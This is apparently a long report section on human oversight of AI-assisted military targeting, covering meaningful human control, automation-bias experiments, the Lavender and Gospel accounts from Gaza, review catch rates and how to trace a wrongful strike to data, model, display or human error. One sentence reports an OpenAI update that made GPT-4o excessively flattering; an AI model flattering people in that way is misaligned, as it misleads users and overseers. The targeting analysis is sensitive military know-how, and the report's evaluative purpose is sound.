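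### Meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons, starting with the British campaign group Article 36, have long demanded "meaningful human control", but for years nobody defined it in enough detail for an engineer or a lawyer to apply. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered a definition based on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe phobia may recognise a good reason to go outside and still be unable to act on it, so his behaviour fails this test. The paper applies a similar test to people and machines working together, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

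The tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant human reasons for acting. If there were children at the target, the system would detect them, and the attack would stop because the people behind it regard children as a reason to stop. If there were none, it would not report any. A run of correct answers isn't enough to meet the condition, because the system must also respond correctly if the facts are different. Researchers once trained an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very reliably, but then found that it was relying on snow in the background. An algorithm that recognised military compounds by their perimeter walls would similarly mistake a walled hospital for a military compound.

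The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understood what it could do and their own responsibility for its effects. That person need not be the last one to act. Pilots, for example, normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Their responsibility lies mostly in checking beforehand that the cockpit will let them act as they should, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. Similarly, a commander should find out before a campaign how old the records the software uses are and under what conditions its vision algorithms fail.

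Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike. An automatic gun that shoots down rockets could satisfy both. But a commander who approves fifty strikes based on outdated files fails the tracking condition if he or she would still have approved them all had one of the buildings been a clinic.

Rule-writers can use this definition to test any approval step by asking which facts, if they were different, would lead the person to refuse. If none of the facts that person can see would do so, the step provides little control. But the definition doesn't specify how reliably a system must track the facts or whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. Their conditions are better for identifying an inadequate procedure than for certifying a good one.

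### The case against a blanket rule

Missile defence is the clearest exception. If a ship first detects a sea-skimming missile 25 kilometres away, flying at just under the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 80 seconds. An attacker may send dozens at once. If an officer had to approve each interception, some missiles would get through and kill the crew.

Hardly anyone in the debate wants to require a fresh legal judgment for each shot a missile-defence weapon fires, and the ICRC doesn't ask for it. The ICRC (2016) observed that people keep control of such weapons by other means: the weapon performs one task, engages mainly objects, operates in a limited area for a limited time, and has somebody who can switch it off. These weapons can work without a fresh judgment for each shot because an incoming missile is a military object wherever it is, and shooting it down usually endangers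 few civilians. The exception therefore doesn't extend to a strike on a building, even an urgent one.

A deeper objection is that machines might obey the law better than people do, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009. According to Asaro, Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would hold the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders as constraints and block any action they prohibit. Arkin added that a robot does not need to protect itself. It can risk destruction by holding fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, and so might avoid some of the mistakes that soldiers make.

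Asaro replies that whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably is a separate question from whether it should. In 2012 he also doubted that software could weigh conflicting interpretations of a rule. That doubt now looks mistaken, since language models do this all the time, though no public data show how accurately they would do it in a targeting cell. The ICRC replied in 2021 with an argument that doesn't depend on the limits of the technology. It said the proper comparison is between people who choose their targets and people who launch weapons without choosing the specific target, and that launching without choosing makes the effects harder to foresee. The claim about foreseeing effects is plausible as a general tendency, but it is empirical, and a good enough sensor could make it false in some settings.

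Arkin's point about fear also supports remote control, since a drone's operator isn't in danger either and often has time to wait. But his argument still strongly supports letting software block a strike. A program that looks for children, ambulances or the red cross emblem could stop an attack that a person had approved, and the person could still refuse one that the program allowed. Requiring a strike to pass both checks would probably prevent more wrongful strikes than either check alone, though false alarms would also block some lawful attacks. This is compatible with a rule that a person must approve every strike.

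People also misidentify targets without AI's help. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans. Three days later US forces were looking for a second attacker, supposedly in a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews and analysts followed one such car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The analysts thought the water containers he was loading held explosives. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's day.

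The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). The drone video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, although Said thought a viewer could easily have missed the child at the time. He recommended that a separate team challenge the main team's conclusions before similar strikes.

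People performed every step of the Kabul strike. They had several hours and live video, more than most approvers get, so the case is strong evidence that human approval isn't sufficient. It's weaker evidence for handing the decision to software. A program given the same tip about a white Corolla might well have followed the same car. But one used only to search the video for children might have stopped the launch.

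The last objection is that a nominal approval can make a bad process look respectable. Asaro writes that a poorly trained person who sits before a stream of designated targets and presses a button for each may be "no better than an automaton". The ICRC calls someone who launches an attack on the software's output alone a "human rubber stamp". In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, calls the time operators have to review target packages "exceedingly small". A nominal approval may even be worse than none, because analysts who expect a commander to catch their mistakes can take less care, while the commander assumes the analysts have already checked.

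This objection is correct about many real procedures, but abolishing the approval would leave the target just as poorly checked. It would be better to specify what the approver must have seen and test whether reviewers given that material catch wrong targets. It would also help if headquarters could never cite a signature as proof that someone had verified the target.

### Positions in between

Some proposals let a person approve a class of targets instead of each one. A commander might authorise attacks on a certain type of enemy submarine within a patrol zone and leave the weapon to recognise them. The ICRC would permit this only for military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A weapon that searches for a submarine's sonar signature is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that searches for a model of civilian truck that enemy soldiers are using may attack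 families fleeing in the same model. The ICRC would also rule out any autonomous weapon designed or used to attack people directly, which is stricter than the American directive.

Limits on place and duration work by reducing the number of chances for a mistake. Suppose civilian trucks that resemble the target enter an area at a rate of two per square kilometre per hour, and the weapon mistakes one in a hundred of them for a military truck. The expected number of mistaken attacks is the rate multiplied by the area, the time and the share of errors:

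- 5 square kilometres for half an hour: 2 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05
- 50 square kilometres for five hours: 2 × 50 × 5 × 0.01 = 5

A weapon used over ten times the area for ten times as long makes a hundred times as many mistakes. A cap on the number of strikes also limits the damage if the error rate is much higher than in testing. The ICRC goes further and would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. That would remove most of the risk, but it would also rule out using these weapons in most land warfare, which helps explain why military powers resist it.

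Larry Lewis, who founded the autonomy and AI centre at the Center for Naval Analyses and advised the US government on civilian harm, thinks the debate has the wrong focus. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and AI that merely copies existing tasks will speed up such errors. A military that doesn't assess the results can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

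Lewis is probably right that checking strikes afterwards matters more than whether a person is in the loop or on it, at least over a long campaign. Without those checks, nobody knows how often the approvers are wrong, and claims about the value of human review are guesswork. But the checks come too late for the first victims, and at the pace of the Iran war's first day, investigators could have examined only a handful of strikes before the next ones followed. The checks can prevent later wrongful strikes only if somebody has the authority to act on the findings. The ICRC recommends that armed forces have a procedure for suspending a decision-support system once a review finds a problem, until they have fixed and retested it.

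### Which design suits which target

These arguments point to a different rule for each kind of target:

| Target | Nominate | Validate | Authorise | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed site | Software may propose | A person, from recent and independent evidence | A commander, site by site | Required for as long as the weapon allows |
| Moving target | Software may propose | A person who is watching it | A commander, for each strike with narrow exceptions | Required, by someone who is still watching |
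| Incoming missile | Software | Software, against a profile that people have tested | A commander, by activating the weapon for a set place and time | Required, by switching the weapon off |

For a fixed site, most of the effort should go into validation, because there is usually time and the likely error is one that a commander can't see in the file. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials describe a human review of such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices an anomaly can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. But a reviewer who sees only the current image may have no reason to ask, so it would be safer to run the comparison on every site and give the reviewer the differences. The ICRC's advice on "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing down at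 certain points, is also easiest to follow here, since a building will still be there after a delay.

Armed forces currently get the most from AI against moving targets, according to Albergotti's sources, but a person also has the least time to check it there. There isn't time to compile a long file on a car, so preventing a wrongful strike depends more on the person watching it and on the power to abort. After the Kabul strike, it would make sense to have a second observer who hasn't heard the first team's theory. If the enemy jams the link, the weapon should not attack by default. An exception for tanks or warships is defensible where no civilians are present and the commander has limited the area, the time and the number of strikes, but it shouldn't cover people or ordinary vehicles.

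Requiring a person to approve each shot at an incoming missile would lead to more deaths and prevent few errors. Human judgment belongs earlier, in testing the weapon and choosing when to turn it on. Aircraft are a harder case because they can look like missiles or enemy jets on radar and have people inside. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado as a missile, and the crew fired and killed both airmen. The automatic mode should therefore exclude anything that might be a piloted aircraft, and an officer should decide whether to fire on it. Officers can also be wrong, as in 1988, when the overwhelmed crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. A commander who has the choice should therefore also keep these weapons away from civilian air routes.

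## Testing whether a human review can catch errors

A person can review a strike at the right step and still miss almost every error. Two numbers would show how well a review works: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong targets that reviewers refuse, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct targets that they refuse. No armed force seems to publish either number for AI-assisted targeting, so outsiders have to judge a review by the conditions the reviewers work under and by how people performed in experiments that resemble the job.

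A reviewer needs enough time, information that is independent of the recommendation, and both the power and the willingness to refuse.

### Conditions for a useful review

Time is the easiest of these to measure. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives an example in which people without AI identify a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates fifty a day. A staff that once had a year to check its list would then face the same number every two days. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that AI also removes pauses in which people do much of their checking and doubting. A minimum review time alone won't restore them, because reviewers can spend it rereading the recommendation. It is better to list the checks a reviewer must finish and base the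 minimum time on how long they take.

Information is independent if it could be right when the system is wrong. A fresh satellite image is independent, but a language model's summary of the target folder is not, nor is a colleague's signature if the colleague read only that folder. Reviewers also can't weigh what the software left out. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap", in which the system filters out some options before the commander sees anything, so the commander may not know there was a choice to make.

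Reviewers' power to refuse a target depends partly on rank and procedure. A junior analyst needs a way to block a target without having to persuade the officer who wants the strike. Making reviewers willing to refuse is harder. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute points out that commanders who follow their own intuition and turn out to be wrong may look negligent, while those who followed the AI can say that they used the most advanced tool available. An investigator can look for signs of this reluctance in the records by checking how often reviewers refused a target and what happened to those reviewers afterwards. If they approved several thousand targets in a row, either the list was nearly perfect or they weren't really reviewing it.

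Reviewers, like commanders, should be able to refuse lawful targets. Armed forces have often left such targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Shereshevsky and his co-author Yuval Shany argue that AI weakens this restraint by supplying far more lawful targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, but it implies that a reviewer who checks only for legality will do little to limit the destruction.

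### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Crews have trusted their machines both too little and too much. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship shot it down about seven minutes later. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigators made the narrower finding that the ship's recorded data showed a climbing plane sending a civilian transponder code, while men in the control room reported a descending fighter. In both accounts, the crew had correct information on their screens but acted on a false belief.

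Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output in favour of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

The Patriot crews of 2003 accepted incorrect output. On 23 March the software labelled the returning British Tornado an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The plane's identification signal wasn't getting through, and according to the British account the crew had about a minute to decide. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the two accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and identification equipment and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

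Crews could not have known in advance whether to trust their systems more, which might have saved the airliner, or less, which might have saved the jets. The sailors on the Vincennes could have settled the matter by reading the altitude again. The soldiers who fired on the Tornado had much less to check the label against, because their battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace.

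### Experiments with military decisions

Most early experiments on automation bias used pilots or small American samples. Horowitz and Kahn instead surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of the plane's features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could keep their answer or switch. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

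Participants with the least AI experience changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with moderate experience and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. If that's right, a short introduction to AI could make a reviewer more credulous.

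There is little evidence for the top of the curve, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Switching is also not necessarily a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing between two options would get 2.5, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice. The study is better evidence of who takes a machine's advice than of how many errors result.

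Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured the errors. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could verify the answer by looking:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
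| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. It is more useful for judging a review than the percentages above it, because those also include rounds in which the AI was right.

The cadets did better than the public, and Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may be one reason, but they can't show that it was. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but it can't rule out other differences between people who choose a military academy and people who don't. The experiment also didn't test whether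 participants would overlook something because the software had failed to flag it, since they always received advice before they could revise an answer.

The rejections of correct advice are also a concern, because a reviewer who refuses nearly everything the software proposes will catch most wrong targets but also stop many lawful attacks, and commanders are unlikely to keep such a review for long. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the testing covered the problem at hand. But if a developer tested a system thoroughly on recognising vehicles, a reviewer could trust it too much on how a building is being used.

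The largest experimental study with serving personnel found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Giving participants more detailed information closed the gap. A commenter on Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reprints the study's abstract, cites the paper's tables as showing that more vengeful participants approved more strikes.

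Shereshevsky is right that lawyers and ethicists had often assumed automation bias in targeting without testing for it. But a preference for human sources doesn't show how many wrong targets people catch. Suppose participants approved 80% of wrong targets from officers and 70% of those from software. The result would count as algorithm aversion, even though the reviewers would have missed most of the wrong targets. The participants also knew that researchers would look at their answers, and an experiment can't easily reproduce the conditions of reviewing a fiftieth file on a night shift.

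### When people can check for themselves

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) got a very different result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their 135 participants took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then came back without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot, which had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72.1% of rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8% in the rounds with disagreement.

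*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment that found no such effect. Officer cadets took the role of a gunner covering colleagues from a distance. They watched clips of a stranger who approached and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and they had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had a correct AI label, some a false one and some none. The labels made no significant difference for 54 cadets who saw clear footage, or for 27 others who saw darkened and blurred footage.

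The results probably differ because the Australian cadets could look at the object themselves, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. The samples were small, though, and a test of 27 people can't rule out a moderate effect. The cadets also ignored helpful labels as well as false ones. When a figure in military clothing had a false label, cadets decided correctly an estimated 94% of the time if he held a rifle but only 32% if he held a camera, even in clear footage. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape. Correct labels made no measurable difference, even though following one could have saved the man with the camera.

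People who can see the evidence can still miss an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists examined and rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

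A mammogram is harder to interpret than a man holding a rifle, and that difference seems to affect how much people defer to software. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer more as the software's output gets harder to corroborate. Target review includes both easy and hard tasks, since a tank is much easier to confirm than the use of a building. Reviewers will therefore probably defer to the software most on harder judgments, such as how a building is used, where an error is most likely to kill civilians.

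### Training and explanations

Most rules for military AI rely on training to prevent automation bias. The medical evidence suggests that training isn't enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with unaltered advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

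These physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, close to what reviewers in a busy targeting cell might have, and could use their usual reference works. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training reduced the damage. But it does show that AI-literacy training isn't enough to make someone reliable at catching the software's errors.

A warning attached to the individual case worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, again with serious errors in three of six recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by language models from three different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though with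 large uncertainty (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9 points). A cue like this is cheap and takes almost no time to read.

A targeting cell could use the same traffic light, but it would catch only some errors. Three models might give different answers about an ambiguous image, which would turn the light red. If all three relied on the same outdated entry for a building, their answers would probably match, and the reviewer would see a green light for the wrong target.

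Explanations have a mixed record. In the Israeli experiments, participants who saw more of the underlying information became as willing to approve targets from the software as targets from human officers. The researchers describe this as more thoughtful evaluation, and it may be, but higher approval is an improvement only if the targets are right. In medicine, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which clinicians did worse with a biased model, and explanations only partly corrected this.

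Explanations are probably more useful to a reviewer when they include something to check rather than only justifying the recommendation. "High confidence, consistent with a military compound" is only a justification, whereas a note that the site's use was last confirmed nine years ago, from one source, would give almost anyone a reason to pause.

Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 300 correct targets has learned to see checking as a waste of time. A system right 99% of the time may still be much safer than one right 90% of the time, but its reviewers will have to work harder to stay alert, and the people writing the rules shouldn't assume that those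 reviewers will catch the same share of errors.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known account of human review failing in a real war concerns Israel's campaign in Gaza after October 2023. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets told him about Lavender, a program that marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

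Lavender proposed people as targets, while a separate program, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposed buildings and other structures. A former officer had told +972 that Gospel turned the army into a "mass assassination factory". According to The Conversation, a third system called Where's Daddy? tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families. A strike on a correctly identified militant could therefore still kill many civilians, and checking his identity would not prevent this.

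The officers in Abraham (2024), *'Lavender'*, said that early in the war the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and did not require anyone to examine why the program had chosen a person or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said that he and his colleagues usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. He recalled that they had done fuller checks at first but came to rely on the system.

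The army had reportedly checked a sample of Lavender's output by hand and found about 90% of it correct, which the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives as a 10% error rate. At that rate, a list of 10,000 names would include 1,000 misidentified people. Abraham's sources said the people misidentified included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and men who shared a militant's name or nickname. Checking the target's sex would catch entries that pointed to women but almost none of the other errors, even if reviewers spent ten minutes on it instead of 20 seconds.

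The Israeli army disputes this account and says the program's output is only advisory. Defenders of its procedures add that AI is used only in an early intelligence-gathering stage, and that intelligence officers and legal advisers later review each proposed target. If this was always done, the 20 seconds were one step of a longer review. But the officers claimed that in the first weeks nobody did the further checking for these lists.

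Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect", citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. However, they say this only in a footnote and don't examine the controversy further. Outsiders have no access to the logs that would show how long officers spent on each name, so the 20-second average has been neither established nor disproved.

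The dispute matters less for the design of a review than it might seem. If commanders decided that a score from the program was good enough, a reviewer who approved in seconds was following policy, and the people to question are those who set the threshold. This may also explain why the Israeli experiments and the reports from Gaza differ so much. Participants in an experiment were free to distrust the software, while the officers Abraham interviewed were under orders to adopt its lists. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an armed force instructs its staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the harm comes from that decision and not from any individual's bias.

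### How much extra time helps

Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 proposed targets and 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours without a break. Together they have 240 hours, an average of 14.4 minutes per target.

Suppose also that 20 of the targets are wrong. If the reviewers catch 70% of these, they refuse 14 and the force strikes 6. If they catch 35%, they refuse 7 and the force strikes 13. Staffing is the same in both cases, so a headquarters that reports only the number of reviewers and their hours leaves out the most important figure, the share of wrong targets they catch.

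The lower catch rate could arise in the following way. Ten of the wrong targets come from misread images, and reviewers who look carefully catch 70% of them. The other ten are buildings that were once military and now have a civilian use, and the database still has the old description. The software used that record and the reviewers read it too, with no newer evidence. They catch none of these ten. Now compare two ways of improving the review, assuming that twice the time would raise the catch rate for misread images to 90%, and that a recent image of each site would reveal 70% of the changed buildings:

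| Hypothetical review | Misread images struck | Outdated records struck | Total struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 minutes, same record as the software | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 28.8 minutes, same record as the software | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 14.4 minutes, with a recent image of each site | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Doubling the review time prevents wrongful strikes on two targets, and using the recent image prevents them on seven. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the ten in the middle column stay the same however long the reviewers study the record.

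Adding reviewers has the same limit. If two reviewers each miss 30% of the misread images, and do so independently, only 9% will get past both. But if both rely on the same outdated record, they and the commander who signs after them will approve the same ten buildings, and all three approvals will depend on one old entry.

A stricter review also rejects more correct targets. If reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of the 980 correct targets, the force cannot strike 49 of them, at least until someone reviews them again. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of target, since for fixed sites a wrongful refusal often only delays the strike.

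Real lists differ from this example because staff prepare many of the targets in advance. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, but analysts may have spent days, not minutes, on some of them long before. Information prepared early can also go out of date. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, who said in a documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said many records had gone years without review and that managers accepted this. An investigator should therefore ask how long people worked on each target in total and when somebody last confirmed what the building was used for.

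A headquarters can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting files it knows to be wrong. Doing this in an exercise puts no one at risk. The SEP-1 review similarly recommends simulations for clinicians that include deliberately mistaken AI advice. The test needs a fairly large number of planted files. If reviewers catch 14 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 50% to about 85%. If they catch 140 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 63% to 76%. Some of the files also have to cover buildings whose use has changed since the last database entry. A test with only misread images would have scored the reviewers in the example at 70%, twice their real catch rate.

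## Telling a model's error from a data error or a human error

Woodcock and Dorsey, writing about the school in Minab, argue that software can work as designed and still turn an old mistake in a database into a target. They therefore consider the usual question after a wrongful strike, whether the AI made a mistake, too narrow. An investigator will usually learn more by tracing the steps from the intelligence record to the commander's approval. At each step, the investigator asks what went in, what came out, and whether the strike would still have happened if that step had worked.

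### Five kinds of error

Suppose that a strike destroys a clinic in a building that was once a military warehouse. Any of five errors could be behind it:

| Error | What happened | Evidence that would show it | Counterfactual to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated input | The database still lists a warehouse | The date and source of the entry, compared with images taken before the strike | With a correct entry, would anyone have proposed the building? |
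| Wrong model output | The data are right, but the software labels the building a warehouse | The same model version gives the same label when investigators rerun the original input | With the right label, would the building have reached the commander? |
| Misleading display or ranking | The software's output includes "possibly a clinic", but the screen shows only a military icon near the top of a list | A copy of the screen, compared with the stored output | With an accurate screen, would the operator have stopped? |
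| Missed warning | An analyst reports the clinic, but nobody acts on the message | Messages and alerts, with the times at which people opened them | If the right person had read it, was there still time to stop the strike? |
| Wrong approval | The commander has clear signs of a clinic and approves anyway | What the commander saw, and how other officers judge the same file | With a careful decision on the same file, would the strike have gone ahead? |

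A model can produce a wrong output from accurate data. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a Pentagon research test in which eight Marines got past a system trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. The camera images were accurate, but the software failed to detect the Marines in them. A display can also cause an accident by itself. The paper cites a 2017 accident on the destroyer USS John S. McCain, in which a confusing navigation interface led to the deaths of ten sailors.

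To run the counterfactual test, the investigator supposes that one link had been correct, leaves the others as they were and estimates whether the strike would still have happened. More than one link can cause the same strike. Either a correct database entry or a warning that reached the commander would have saved the clinic, so an investigator who finds one cause still needs to check the other links.

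The test can also miss causes if investigators correct only one error at a time. Suppose a database lists a clinic as a warehouse, and a vision algorithm separately mistakes its ambulance bay for a loading dock. If investigators correct only the database entry, the building stays on the target list because of the algorithm's label, and if they correct only the label, it stays there because of the entry. Tested alone, neither error would appear to have caused the strike. When no single correction would have prevented a strike, investigators should test corrections in pairs.

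When a person made the decision, investigators can only estimate how much correcting the file would have changed the chance of a refusal. They could give the original file to 20 officers who don't know the case and a corrected file to 20 others, each mixed in with files on ordinary targets. If 4 officers refuse the original and 16 refuse the corrected version, the correction raises the chance of a refusal from 20% to 80%. That result would also suggest that most officers would have approved the original file, so replacing the commander would probably not have saved the clinic.

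Experts can classify the same event in opposite ways. Kahn and colleagues write that Iran Air Flight 655 was shot down because people rejected a machine's correct identification. Crootof writes that the Aegis system gave the airliner the icon of an Iranian fighter jet, and that the crew deferred to it despite contrary data. The first account implies that the crew should have trusted the system more, while the second implies that they should have trusted it less. An investigator would need to know what was on the crew's screens, minute by minute, to choose between these accounts.

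### Why it is hard to blame a model

A single screen can show output from several models. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, a language model from xAI, generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 96 hours of the Iran war. Claude was reportedly in the same system, along with computer vision software. A paragraph on the screen might combine a vision label, a database entry and a language model's summary of both. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) says that users of such layered systems need an explanation of each layer and of how the layers work together, and calls this highly challenging.

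The code that connects the models can also fail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a customer service program that looks up a buyer's past orders before giving advice. When the order database temporarily rejects requests, the program gives generic advice instead. A targeting assistant that couldn't open the latest imagery might similarly answer from an older report. This would look like a model error to an officer reading the answer, although the model never received the imagery.

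A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer in a replay is weak evidence that the model didn't make the original error. If a model makes a certain mistake in one run out of ten, investigators who rerun it ten times have about a 35% chance of never seeing the mistake (0.9 to the tenth power). With 30 runs, the chance falls to about 4%.

Developers also replace models and settings, sometimes without fully understanding the effects. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI wasn't sure why, but suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly. A military investigator will often lack the full access that OpenAI had to its model and training data.

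Sometimes investigators can't establish whether a strike involved AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find the targets. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, and The Independent asked whether AI was to blame. A spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

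The second answer undermines the first, because a lack of indications means little if nobody kept the records that would contain them. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the group has reviewed hundreds of the US military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to select the target. Other records may exist but be classified, and an outside investigator can't tell a missing log from a secret one.

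A record of a person's approval may not show what that person relied on. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Project Maven, quotes an officer describing rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Unless the software also stores what the officer opened and for how long, each of these acceptances looks the same in the log as one made after ten minutes of checking.

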